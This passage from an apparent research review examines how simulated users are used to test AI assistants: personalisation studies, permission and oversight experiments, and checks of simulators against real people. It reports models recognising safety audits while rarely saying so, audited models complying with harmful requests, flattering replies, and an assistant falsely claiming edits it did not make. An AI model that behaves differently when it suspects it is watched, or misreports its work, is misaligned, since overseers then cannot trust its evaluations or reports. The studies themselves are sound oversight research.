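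These shifts were scripted, the simulated customer often announced them, and many added a request without cancelling an earlier one. All three agents are also old now. The study shows that agents with similar overall scores can differ greatly in how they handle a shift, but it can't show how much a shift lowers success because it doesn't compare the same tasks with and without one.

The more common such customers are, the more they would lower an agent's overall score. In the tests by Devanathan and colleagues, self-correction lowered the pass rate by more than 33 points. If one customer in ten corrected themselves this way and the rest were cooperative, the overall pass rate would fall by a little over three points. If three in ten did, it would fall by about ten. Testing the 14 behaviours can reveal an agent's weaknesses, but forecasting its overall score requires knowing how often real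 customers show each behaviour.

Forgetting needs a different experiment, because a customer who has forgotten something can't correct the mistake without help. Suppose the agent says that the dim lamp is final sale, and ten messages later the customer orders it, planning to return it if she doesn't like it. An agent tested only on customers with perfect recall never has to decide whether to repeat the warning. A developer could measure the effect by running the same tasks twice, once with an ordinary simulated customer and once with one whose memory is restricted in one of the ways described earlier.

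## Personalised assistants judged by simulated users

Only the user can judge whether a personalised assistant suits her, whereas a program can check whether a shop's agent exchanged the right lamp. A simulated user that judges in her place must share her tastes, so the task tests individual fidelity. Developers rely heavily on simulated users for this purpose. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, reviewed 31 papers on personalisation from a leading language-technology conference in 2025. Of these, 18 used data sets of synthetic users, and only two included a study with real end users.

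The most direct evidence on whether simulated users can judge personalised assistants comes from *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It ran the same experiment with 530 people and with GPT-4o playing each of them.

### Four assistants compared by people

The participants had all taken part in PRISM, a 2023 study in which 1,500 people described how they wanted AI to behave, talked to a range of models and rated the replies. About two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, came back to compare four assistants:

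- The generic assistant was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with public weights, as Meta released it.
- The pooled assistant was the same model after further training on all the PRISM ratings together.
- The individual assistant had similar training, but also used a short numerical code for each participant, learned from that person's own ratings.
- The prompted assistant was a Llama model whose instructions described the participant, using either demographic details alone or those details and a summary of the person's preferences.

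Each participant completed four rounds, one each on a free topic, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. In each round they sent the same opening message to all four assistants, without knowing which was which, and continued the four conversations side by side for at least two minutes. They then ranked the assistants and rated each from 0 to 100.

On average, participants rated the individual assistant 5.8 points higher than the generic one, the pooled assistant 4.3 points higher and the prompted assistant 3.6 points lower. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on people's ratings in general. Including the participant's own ratings added only about 1.5 points, and the rankings showed no clear difference between the individual and pooled assistants. Both wrote longer replies than the generic assistant, and participants tended to prefer longer replies.

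### The same comparison with simulated users

GPT-4o played each participant using the person's demographic details and what they had written in 2023 about their values and how AI should behave. In the first of two main conditions, the transcript condition, GPT-4o read the participant's four real conversations from a round and ranked the assistants. In the conversation condition, it was told only the theme, held its own conversations with the four assistants, and then ranked them. The conversation condition is closer to how developers use simulators, since they usually have no real conversations to start from.

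Kirk and colleagues used all the rankings to estimate each assistant's overall chance of coming first. With people, the estimate was 0.31 for the individual assistant, 0.30 for the pooled one, 0.22 for the generic one and 0.17 for the prompted one. The correlation between the human and simulated estimates was 0.99 in the transcript condition and 0.98 in the conversation condition.

They compared individual rankings using Kendall's τ (tau), which is based on pairs. Four assistants form six pairs. If C is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite orders, then

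τ = (C − D) / 6

Suppose a participant ranks four assistants A, B, C, D from best to worst, and the simulator ranks them B, A, D, C. The two rankings disagree on the order of A and B and of C and D, but agree on the other four pairs, so τ is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and random ones average 0.

| Prediction of a participant's ranking | Average τ | Favourite identified |
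|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, transcript condition | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o, conversation condition | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| The participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |
| Random ranking | 0 | 25% |

A τ of 0.22 means GPT-4o put 61% of pairs in the same order as the participant, compared with 50% for guessing. In the conversation condition, it matched the participant on about 56%. Even the ranking in the example above, where the simulator picks the wrong favourite, is closer to the participant's than GPT-4o's rankings were on average in either condition.

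### Why the average can be right when individuals are wrong

A prediction that ignores the participant would do about as well as GPT-4o. Based on the human figures, using the same ranking of assistants for everyone (individual, pooled, generic, prompted) would give an average τ of about 0.18 and identify the favourite about 31% of the time. GPT-4o did slightly better than this with the real transcripts. In the conversation condition, its τ was lower than the fixed ranking's, and it identified the favourite only about one percentage point more often.

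GPT-4o did not know which assistant was which, so it could not have used this fixed order. But it could get the averages right by favouring the kinds of reply that most people like. It preferred longer, more specific and more flattering replies about as strongly as the participants did. These preferences would be enough to predict which assistant is more popular, but not which participants disagree with the majority. The digital twins had a similar weakness, since much of their apparent accuracy came from staying close to the average answer.

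The correlation of 0.99 is also less informative than it sounds because it compares only four assistants, two of which people liked almost equally. In the transcript condition, GPT-4o reversed the order of the individual and pooled assistants. Developers of personalised assistants most need this comparison because it shows whether learning one person's preferences adds anything to training on everyone's. Yet the correlation would still be 0.99 if the human figures of 0.31 and 0.30 were swapped and the other two left unchanged.

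The reversal is not strong evidence that GPT-4o is biased against personalisation. People's rankings implied that the individual assistant would beat the pooled one only 51% of the time, which could easily be due to chance. In the conversation condition, GPT-4o ranked all four assistants in the same order as people did. But a developer could not tell from a high correlation whether the simulator can determine which of the individual and pooled assistants people prefer.

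A third condition shows that a high correlation can also hide a more serious mistake. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o the participant's real opening message and let it continue the conversations. The correlation was 0.95, but GPT-4o ranked the prompted assistant above the generic one, whereas people clearly preferred the generic one. A developer would have wrongly concluded that adding personal details to the instructions made this assistant more popular. (People's dislike of the prompted assistant was largely due to its shorter replies, so it does not show that such details are always harmful.)

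### What people's own consistency measures

The participants' τ of 0.57 measures how well their ratings agree with their rankings of the same conversations, given in the same sitting, not how stable their preferences are over time. Even within that sitting, in about 31% of rounds the assistant they rated highest was not the one they ranked first.

If participants had ranked the same transcripts again two weeks later, their two answers might have agreed less, because they could no longer rely on remembering the first, or more, because they would have been answering the same type of question twice. The true self-consistency ceiling could therefore be above or below 0.57.

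0.57 is probably too high a standard for the conversation condition. GPT-4o judged its own conversations, while the participant judged different ones. A person who talked to the same four assistants again might also rank them differently, because a new conversation can go better or worse. A fairer comparison would have participants repeat the whole experiment.

People's preferences also depended on how the researchers measured them. In 72.3% of cases, participants would pay most for the assistant they rated highest. But these stated preferences matched their behaviour, such as which assistant they wrote to most, in only about 30% to 39% of cases. A simulator that predicted every ranking correctly could still be wrong about which assistant people would use.

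### Inconsistency that depends on the order of the list

GPT-4o was also inconsistent, but unlike people, it favoured the assistant listed first. The order was random, so each position should have been ranked best in about 25% of rounds. In the conversation condition, GPT-4o ranked the first-listed assistant best in 44.9% of rounds and the last-listed one best in only 7.2%. With the real transcripts, the figures were 33.8% and 15.0%. People ranked the first-listed assistant best in 24.1% of rounds and the last-listed one best in 28.6%.

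In the conversation condition, moving an assistant from first to last lowered its chance of winning by about 38 percentage points, more than the 14-point difference between the best and worst assistants when people judged them. The researchers had instructed GPT-4o not to let the order influence its ranking and had set its temperature low, at 0.1.

The order was random, so this bias mostly cancelled out in the averages, but it made individual predictions worse. If a developer always listed the new assistant first, simulated users might prefer it for that reason alone. Kirk and colleagues recommend randomising the order. Showing the simulator the same conversations in several orders and combining the rankings would probably also improve predictions about one person, but they did not test this.

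Simulated preferences can also conflict when they are expressed as prices. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked language models to estimate what a person would pay, and found that no single set of values could reproduce the models' answers. If the answers were consistent, a customer who would pay $40 for a dim lamp and $30 for a bright one would need $10 in compensation for swapping the dim lamp for the bright one. People's prices and choices also conflict, as the betting experiments showed, so the models' conflicts are unrealistic only if they differ from people's in size or pattern.

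### Flattery between user and assistant

Simulated users flattered the assistants much more than real users did. GPT-5.4 scored each side of the conversations from 1 to 10 for excessive praise and agreement. Simulated users averaged 3.4, while real users averaged 1.2 and 90% of them received the lowest score.

The assistants also responded differently. Kirk and colleagues tested whether flattery by the user or the assistant predicted flattery in the other's next message, after allowing for how flattering the other had already been. They used conversations with the individual and pooled assistants in which the user had written at least three messages.

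| Change in the next message for each extra point of flattery | With people | With simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's flattery → user's next message | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| User's flattery → assistant's reply | +0.15 | −0.08 |

When the users were people, flattery from either the user or the assistant was followed by slightly more from the other. Simulated users also became slightly more flattering after the assistant flattered them, but the assistant then became less flattering. Each side encouraged the other's attempts to build a personal relationship when the users were people, but neither did when they were simulated.

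These statistical associations are small and do not prove that one side's flattery caused the other's. The human result depends on a minority of conversations because so few real users flattered the assistant. The assistants may respond warmly to mild praise but hold back when a user gushes. If so, the difference may come from how much simulated users flatter, and a less effusive simulator might reproduce the human pattern.

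This matters for personalised assistants because people gave flattering replies higher ratings, and training on people's ratings made the assistants more flattering. A developer who used GPT-4o to check whether flattery builds up during a conversation could miss the increase. But the assistants' replies were 0.4 points more flattering overall with simulated users than with people, so a developer who measured the average level of flattery could overestimate it.

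Newer simulators may be too critical instead. *MIMESIS* describes a PRISM conversation in which an assistant falsely tells someone learning English that it has added missing commas. The real user accepted the explanation and kept chatting, while three frontier models playing the user focused on the assistant's inconsistencies. This is only one example, but it resembles GPT-6-Luna's tendency to correct errors that real users let pass.

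### Simulated users who explain their tastes

GPT-4o also gave the assistants more information to personalise with than people did. On the same ten-point scale, simulated users scored 3.9 for volunteering personal information, compared with 2.5 for people. They scored 3.6 for repeating details from their profile word for word, compared with 1.4 for people. The prompt encouraged this by telling GPT-4o to reflect its character's traits and preferences. It also included an example in which the user says they like rock and indie music.

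Suppose a user prefers short answers but never says so. A good assistant would have to notice that she ignores long ones. If a simulated version of her states the preference, the assistant only has to follow an instruction. This probably makes personalisation easier, but Kirk and colleagues did not measure how much it affected the assistants' results.

Simulated users' conversations were also more alike than real participants' conversations. Simulated users tended to discuss general subjects such as remote work and universal basic income, and only people discussed some topics, including abortion and British immigration. Each real participant's conversations varied more from one theme to another. An assistant tested on the simulated users would therefore get less practice at telling which of a person's preferences apply only in some situations.

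### What people wanted two years later

Participants' general wishes for AI changed little in two years, even though the share who used language models every day rose from 5.3% to 32.3%. At the end of the experiment, Kirk and colleagues showed participants their own 2023 descriptions of how AI should behave, and 92.0% agreed that these still represented their preferences.

When the researchers invited participants to edit the descriptions, 46.8% did so, changing an average of 121 characters. At least 39% of participants must therefore have both endorsed their old description and edited it. Some edits only corrected the wording, but others added an exception to a rule or limited it to certain situations. HorizonBench leaves out such partial changes, because its users switch from one preference to a clearly different one. The researchers also sorted the preferences into 20 themes. Only the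 wish for personalised guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8% of participants.

This method probably overstates stability, because participants saw their old answer before giving a new one. In the choice-blindness experiments, people often defended a choice they had never made, so agreeing with an old statement is weak evidence of stability. A stricter test would ask participants to write a new description before comparing it with the old one. General principles may also be more stable than particular choices. Someone can want an honest and polite assistant for years but change her mind about which of two honest and polite answers she prefers.

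GPT-4o worked from the 2023 descriptions, so some of its errors could reflect real changes in what people wanted. But so few people rejected their old descriptions that outdated information is unlikely to be the main reason it predicted their rankings so poorly.

### Giving the simulator a person's past judgments

A more likely reason is that GPT-4o had too little information about each person. It was not given the PRISM ratings that the individual assistant had learned from. It is also an old model, and Kirk and colleagues used it for all their simulations. They note that more advanced simulation methods exist. They have released the paired human and simulated data, which would let others test those methods.

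*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seeing a person's past judgments helps a model predict that person's other preferences. Thirty-two trained annotators compared pairs of AI replies and chose one or said they had no preference. Four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, then received between one and eight of an annotator's judgments and predicted 60 others. The past judgments improved accuracy by up to 9.9 percentage points over a model given no information about the annotator. That was the best result from many combinations of model and information, so the typical gain was smaller.

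The annotators' spoken explanations of their choices improved predictions most, while records of how they had moved through the task often made predictions worse. The models found it harder to predict annotators who often had no preference or who disagreed with the majority. This is a problem for testing personalisation, because people with unusual tastes probably have the most to gain from it. Some of the difficulty may have come from noise in the annotators' responses.

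### Tests with a research assistant and a writing assistant

Balepur and colleagues found that a personalised assistant can look much better in a simulated test than it does to its users. Their assistant infers a researcher's interests from a set of papers, suggests ways to tailor a report, and then writes it. To simulate users, they paired research questions with other scientists' papers. A language-model judge that saw the user's profile chose the personalised suggestions over generic ones 91% to 95% of the time. In a pilot study, five real users liked about 60% of each kind of suggestion.

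These figures are not directly comparable because the judge chose between two sets of suggestions, while people said which individual suggestions they liked. The pilot was also small and used an early version of the assistant. All five users preferred the personalised reports to generic ones, so the result suggests that the judge exaggerated the benefit of personalised suggestions, not that personalisation was useless.

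In a larger study, 21 researchers used the assistant and were satisfied with 73% of what it produced. They complained, among other things, that profiles overstated their expertise and that suggestions were too narrow, problems the automatic tests had missed. Balepur and colleagues then gave four language models the same information each person had seen, along with some examples, and asked them to predict whether that person had liked particular results. None did significantly better than always giving the more common answer.

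Simulated users can also make a personalised assistant look better than it is. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, tested two methods that learn a user's writing style from their edits to summaries. With GPT-4o as the user, both methods reduced editing after a single summary, compared with an assistant that did not learn. With people, only one method improved between the first and last summaries, and only eight people used it.

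Gröner and Chiou doubt that even this improvement was real. The eight participants seemed to cut sentences without rewriting much, and their work showed signs of fatigue. If a user makes fewer changes because she is tired, the assistant will appear to have learned her style. Researchers could distinguish fatigue from learning by occasionally giving her summaries from an assistant that has learned nothing and checking whether she edits those less over time too.

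## Simulated users in tests of human oversight

Many agents ask a person for permission before they do something risky, which protects her only if she refuses the right requests. Suppose the customer with the desk lamp has an agent that shops for her. It asks to buy the lamp, then to add a $12 warranty, then to read her bank transactions to check her budget. If a developer tests the permission system with a simulated customer who refuses the last two requests, but real customers often allow them, the system will look safer than it is.

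### The roles a simulated person plays

In the simplest tests, the simulated user follows a script to approve or refuse an action. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) adapted 100 cases from τ-bench's shop and ran each twice, once with an approval and once with a refusal. The three models completed 96 to 100 of the approved actions and never carried out a refused one. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) gives the agent a user who is silent, asks questions, or sends stock replies such as "Okay, continue." An approval step holds the agent's first change to a file or database but doesn't block violations, because the paper tests the agent's own judgment. Both designs can show how an agent behaves with a given kind of user, but they can't show whether a real user would have made the right decision.

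A simulated person can also answer the agent's questions. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents Ask2Decide, a set of tasks in which an agent plans such things as delivery routes or nurses' shifts. A simulated operator knows facts that the records lack, for example that one van must be back by ten. The operator answers the agent's questions and accepts or rejects its plans.

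Other tests use a language model to check an agent's work. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), a model watches an agent and decides before each irreversible action whether to allow it. The model can intervene only once per run, by replacing the action with another. It does the job of a human supervisor but doesn't imitate a particular person.

Finally, simulated users appear in safety audits, which look for harmful behaviour before a model's release. In Petri, an auditing tool that AI companies use, one model receives a short description of what to test, invents a situation, and plays both the user and the software tools. *HumanAgencyBench*, by Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), instead tests assistants with single messages. In some, a simulated user asks the assistant to make an important life decision and promises to act on the answer. The assistant scores well if it leaves the decision to the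 user. Early versions were too easy, so the researchers had the users give reasons why the assistant should decide, such as being under stress. These messages put pressure on the assistant, but a user who sends only one can't forget anything or change their mind.

### What people approve

People often approve actions they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of the agent's 18 scripted actions were necessary for the assigned task, and seven went beyond it, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

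One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action. They allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions and 40.3% of the unnecessary ones, and took about eight seconds per decision. The 40.3% figure depends on what counts as going too far. Nearly nine in ten let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many of them may have welcomed. They allowed the other six unnecessary actions 32% of the time. No real money or messages were at stake, so people may be more careful with their own.

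Another group of 35 first wrote rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. For each kind, they could allow it, be asked each time, or never allow it. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The reason this group was more lenient can't be determined from the study, and some of its members joined after random assignment had ended. But among the participants whom Yan had assigned at random, this group also blocked fewer of these actions than the first group.

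Some people also reversed what they had said a few minutes earlier. Before the simulated day began, participants said whether an assistant should do various things automatically, ask first, or never do them. In the rule-writing group, 56 of the later requests were for something the person had answered "never" to, and they approved 24 of these (43%). This could be response noise, a change of mind, or a reaction to details, since the first question mentioned an unwanted "add-on or pass" and the later request was for $12 travel insurance. The 43% also overstates how often people abandon a "never", because it leaves out those who had turned theirs into a rule, which made the program block the action without asking. Still, 17 of the 35 people approved at least one action they had earlier ruled out, whereas a simulated customer whose persona forbids reading private messages would probably refuse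 every time.

### Repetition and attention

People probably become less careful as requests pile up, but the evidence that this happens with agents' requests is mostly indirect. Yan does not report whether approvals rose over the 18 actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, cites research in which people paid less attention to security warnings after seeing them repeatedly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, which some preferred to answering hundreds of requests per session. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer who tires, but presents the result as a reason to run a study with people. A developer who makes a simulated approver 5% more lenient after each request would therefore be guessing at the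 rate.

Whether people catch an unsafe request depends partly on what they are shown. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), participants approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests when they saw a conventional prompt, 39 when they saw a chronological log of what the agent had done, and 29 when they saw the same facts arranged to show the consequences of the action. The difference between the last two could be due to chance.

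Watching an agent can also narrow a person's attention. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents that operate websites, some of which had dark patterns, designs that trick users into choices they might not otherwise make. Participants followed the agent's path and paid less attention to the rest of the page. Eight said they switched between the agent's written plan and its actions, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. Yet human supervisors are not always too lenient. In 14 of 16 tasks, supervising the agent made people less likely to fall for a dark pattern, largely because they often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected.

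*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers assumed that a coding agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. A simulated programmer that reads every changed line would catch mistakes that these developers would miss.

### Checking that makes people surer of a wrong answer

More time and better tools don't necessarily make people good overseers. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people questions on law, medicine and Lojban (an invented language) and told them that the AI's answers were usually but not always right. Each question had two possible answers, and the AI chose the right one 75% of the time.

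In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after talking to GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the AI's 75%. Half of them first read the AI's arguments for both answers. This made no clear difference to overall accuracy, but it helped when the AI was wrong.

The second study paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each and to research each one online for about 20 minutes after reading GPT-4's answer. Half of them also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. The freelancers got 73% right with the list and 74% without it, and they would have done at least as well by always accepting GPT-4's answer. After the research, they were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This happened even in a later group who received a $15 bonus for most of their correct answers.

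Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. It is reasonable to lean towards an adviser who is usually right, so the first rise in confidence is not evidence of bias. The further rise after research is more worrying, although the evidence online may have been misleading for the questions GPT-4 got wrong, which would have made even an unbiased researcher surer of the wrong answer. Ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answers got 73% right, but they were not part of the randomised experiment. A better test would randomly hide the AI's answers from half the participants and compare the two halves on the questions the AI got wrong.

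A simulated overseer might do much better than these people because it may already know the law or medicine involved. For example, it might object mainly when the assistant is wrong, as GPT-6-Luna did. Telling the simulator to play a non-expert would not remove that knowledge.

### Model overseers that reject correct work

Some language models reject too much when they act as overseers, although the usual worry is that overseers accept too much. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check restaurant recommendations. In each of 19 tasks, a customer set several conditions, such as low prices and good service, and an assistant recommended a restaurant that either met them all or broke exactly one. The overseer also saw extracts from customer reviews. If the restaurant broke a condition, one of the extracts revealed it.

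The researchers presented the recommendation with no record of the work, a short summary, a step-by-step account, or an account with an added claim that the condition in question had been double-checked. They also varied whether each review named its restaurant. They ran every combination three times and collected 4,551 usable judgments.

The overseers caught over 99% of the wrong recommendations whatever the record contained. But without restaurant names on the reviews, they rejected 39% of correct recommendations when there was no record and 60% when there was a detailed one. The worst model, Qwen3-Next-80B, rejected 58% of correct recommendations with no record and 96% with the most elaborate one. The rate rose much less for two Claude models, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

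Signal detection theory separates how well an overseer distinguishes good work from bad from how readily it rejects work of any kind. If H is the share of bad work rejected, F is the share of good work rejected, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, then

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

A negative c means the overseer leans towards rejecting. As the record went from absent to most elaborate, d′ changed little (2.42 to 2.68) while c fell from −0.94 to −1.58, so the models could still tell good recommendations from bad but leaned further towards rejecting. For Yan's first group, the same formulas give a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about +0.7, so these people leaned towards approving.

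Some of the models' rejections were understandable. If a review complains about an $80 meal without naming the restaurant, a cautious overseer has a reason to hesitate, and the models cited this kind of problem in about 60% of the wrongful rejections. Naming the restaurants greatly reduced wrongful rejections, but for the three models other than Claude, the rate still rose as the record became more detailed, in Qwen's case from 25% to 65%. The study doesn't show whether overseers miss errors that are hard to find, because the evidence was always on screen. It also can't show whether a detailed record makes people more suspicious or more trusting, because no people judged the same recommendations.

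### How the wrong stand-in distorts a test

The table shows these results beside those of the two permission studies. The tasks were very different, so the gap between people and models could be much larger or smaller if both faced the same decisions.

| Overseer | Bad requests or work accepted | Good requests or work rejected |
|---|---|---|
| People asked about every action | 40% | 6% |
| People with a conventional prompt | 55% | 8% |
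| People with a prompt showing consequences | 24% | 14% |
| Five models, no record of work | 1% | 39% |
| Five models, detailed record of work | 0% | 60% |

Suppose a shopping agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 50 are harmful. People who behaved like those in the first row would let 20 harmful requests through and refuse 57 good ones. A simulated user that behaved like the models in the last row would stop all 50 but refuse 570 good ones. The developer would conclude that the permission system was very safe but too annoying to use, and might respond by asking for approval less often, which could let more harmful requests through with real customers. A simulated user that replied "Okay, continue" to everything would let all 50 harmful requests through. The system would then look less safe than it is, since people would have stopped 30 of them.

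An inaccurate simulated user can also hide an improvement. The prompt that showed consequences cut people's unsafe approvals by more than half. If a simulated user already refused nearly every unsafe request without that prompt, the prompt would appear to have almost no benefit, and the developer might drop it even though it helps people. Such a simulated user would lack effect fidelity as well as level fidelity.

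These conclusions are inferences from separate experiments. There seems to be no published study in which people and simulated overseers decided whether to approve the same agent actions without being told which were safe.

### People and a simulated operator on the same plans

Tang and colleagues come closest to such a comparison. Nineteen people played the operator in 79 sessions on 22 of the planning tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. An ordinary simulated operator then did each of the same tasks three times.

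After the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of the simulator's. A person might just say that the plan wouldn't work, while the simulator would add that van 1 has to be back by ten. People wrote shorter replies but revealed slightly more facts on average (1.36 against 1.24), so the simulator wasn't more forthcoming in general.

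This difference had little effect on the final plans. With people, 7.6% of them were unworkable, compared with 6.1% with the simulator, and the gap could easily be due to chance. The agent's first plans were unworkable more often with the simulator (48.5%) than with people (32.9%), so a developer who used the simulator and scored only the first plan would have thought the agent worse than it was with people.

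The experiment provides little evidence about what overseers miss, because the participants could see a check of each plan against the true conditions. The researchers provided this check so that non-experts could respond as experts would. In an ordinary workplace, nobody would have told the operator that the plan was wrong. Researchers could repeat the experiment without the check and compare how many bad plans real and simulated operators accept.

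### Whether audited models recognise a simulated user

Models can usually tell an audit from a real conversation when asked to compare the two. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) showed models a transcript of a Petri audit and one of a real conversation, and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the audit about half the time.

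| Audited model | Chose an ordinary audit | Chose an improved audit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

To improve the audits, the researchers had a copy of the audited model criticise each message or tool result before it was sent. The auditor then revised it, and the copy picked the most convincing version.

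The comparison probably exaggerates how often models notice an audit while it is happening, because the question tells them to look for signs of one. The real transcripts were also ordinary chats with ChatGPT, so the models may have recognized some audits by their subject matter. But counting how often models mention a test underestimates how often they notice one. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a report by the policy institute IAPS, the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its suspicion in only 2.3% of interactions.

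None of these figures shows whether models recognised the audit because of the simulated user or for another reason, such as an implausible task or a fake-looking tool result. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates the task from the environment, but counts both the user's messages and the tools' responses as part of the environment. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) starts from real sessions and checks whether the simulated continuation is less realistic than the original. A more direct test would replace only the user's messages in a real conversation and check whether the model noticed.

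More realistic simulated users made both Claude models look less safe in audits and GPT-5.5 look safer. In the ordinary audits, the simulated user often announced a harmful aim and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. In the more realistic ones, the harmful request was part of routine work, and the model complied more often. Both Claude models also gave in more often when a sympathetic user pushed back once. GPT-5.5 behaved better partly because the realistic audits no longer included the blunt harmful requests it had tended to obey.

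## How to check a simulator against real people

A simulator can write messages that pass for human and still decide differently from real people, so checking only its writing is not enough. In *TRACER*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to imitate customers chatting with businesses on a mobile app. Annotators shown one real and one simulated conversation picked out the real one 61.8% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. But about 51% of the real customers gave the business their contact details, compared with 12% of the simulated ones.

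### Whether a conversation looks human

A program can do the annotators' job more cheaply. For *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants shopped for clothes with an AI recommender. They built three simulated shoppers from Google's Gemini models. The first worked from a prompt alone, the second also saw the three most similar human conversations before writing each message, and the third had extra training on the human conversations.

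The researchers trained a small Gemini model to tell real conversations from simulated ones, which raised its accuracy from 57% to 99%. On average, it gave the simulated conversations a 0.004 probability of being real.

This shows that the simulators differ from people, but not that the difference would matter to a shopping agent. A much cruder classifier that looked only at single words and pairs of words was right 92% of the time. Much of the detectable difference between simulated and real shoppers is therefore in their choice of words.

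The score also depends on which simulators the classifier was trained on. When the researchers trained it to recognise only the prompted simulator, it gave conversations from the specially trained simulator an average probability of 0.96 of being human. After it was trained on conversations from that simulator, the average was 0.00. A new simulator may therefore get a high score just because the classifier hasn't been trained to detect its quirks.

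Whether a customer's messages look human has little to do with whether they are consistent. A customer who asks for a dim lamp and later orders a bright one may write two messages that each sound natural.

### Whether the totals match

Another method compares the distributions of real and simulated users' behavior. Meshi and colleagues measured the length of conversations and messages, how often shoppers accepted or rejected a recommendation, and how satisfied they seemed. For each measure, they calculated the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative distributions. Suppose 40% of real shoppers and 70% of simulated ones have finished by their third message. If the gap is no wider at any other point, the statistic is 0.30.

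The two simulators that used human conversations were closer to people on most measures than the one with only a prompt. They still differed from people on most measures, whereas two separate groups of real shoppers were statistically indistinguishable from each other.

A simulator's totals can match those of real users only because two errors cancel out. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found an example in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*. (This is a different Zhou from the one whose team put people into τ-bench.) Their simulated users normally kept conversations going longer than real users did. When the researchers cut the conversations short, the simulated users had less time to check the agent's work and were worse at their job. Yet their mix of messages moved closer to the real one, and its score rose by 18 points out of 100.

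Some behaviours are also hard to count from a transcript. Meshi and colleagues had participants review each finished conversation and report how they had felt at every turn. A language model that judged satisfaction from the transcript barely agreed with these reports (a Kendall's τ of 0.17), and human observers did no better (0.16). But the model and the observers agreed fairly well with each other (0.58). Agreement between a model and human annotators is therefore weak evidence that either has judged the user's state of mind correctly. Both would probably have similar trouble telling whether a user had forgotten something or changed her mind.

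### Whether simulated users rank assistants as people do

A developer who only needs a simulator to show which of several assistants is best can check directly whether its ratings agree with people's. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison using 909 conversations in which people worked with assistants on mathematics or on writing a document. The best simulators had a profile of the user, with details such as background and writing style, and their ratings had a Spearman correlation of about 0.7 with people's on both tasks.

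Spearman's correlation compares ranks, so it doesn't change when simulated users raise every assistant's success rate by the same amount. If three assistants succeed with 60%, 50% and 40% of real people but with 90%, 80% and 70% of simulated users, the correlation is still 1. It is therefore useful for choosing an assistant, but not for predicting how often that assistant will fail with real people.

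Simulators that rank agents more accurately don't always imitate users more closely. Zhou and colleagues ran six simulators on the same 351 real sessions with nine agents. The simulator from *SimulatorArena* ranked the agents best, with a Kendall's τ of 0.67, meaning it put 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the right order. One based on Claude Sonnet 5 got 26 pairs right but kept much closer to the goals, requirements and manner of the users it was playing. The study based the right order on real users' reactions, but the same language model labelled both the real and the simulated reactions, so any bias in that model could affect both.

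### Whether behaviour changes when the assistant does

*ConvApparel*'s most useful check tests the simulator with an assistant unlike any it has learned from. Meshi and colleagues secretly sent about one shopping task in five to a bad recommender. Its prompt told it to be unhelpful and confusing, for example by subtly misreading keywords, and its search engine had only part of the information about each item. People were more frustrated with the bad recommender than with the good one (average scores of 0.16 and 0.06) and less satisfied (0.23 and 0.38). They also accepted fewer of its recommendations, but that difference could be due to chance.

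The researchers call the check counterfactual validation. It has three steps:

1. The simulator learns only from conversations with the good recommender.
2. It then shops with the bad one.
3. The researchers compare the change in its behaviour with the change in people's.

In a Google Research post also called *ConvApparel*, Meshi and Goldman (2026) report that the prompted simulator remained "unnaturally polite and patient". The two simulators that had learned from human conversations showed more frustration, asked more clarifying questions and accepted fewer recommendations, as people did. The simulator that was given example conversations also adapted in the other direction, from the bad recommender to the good one.

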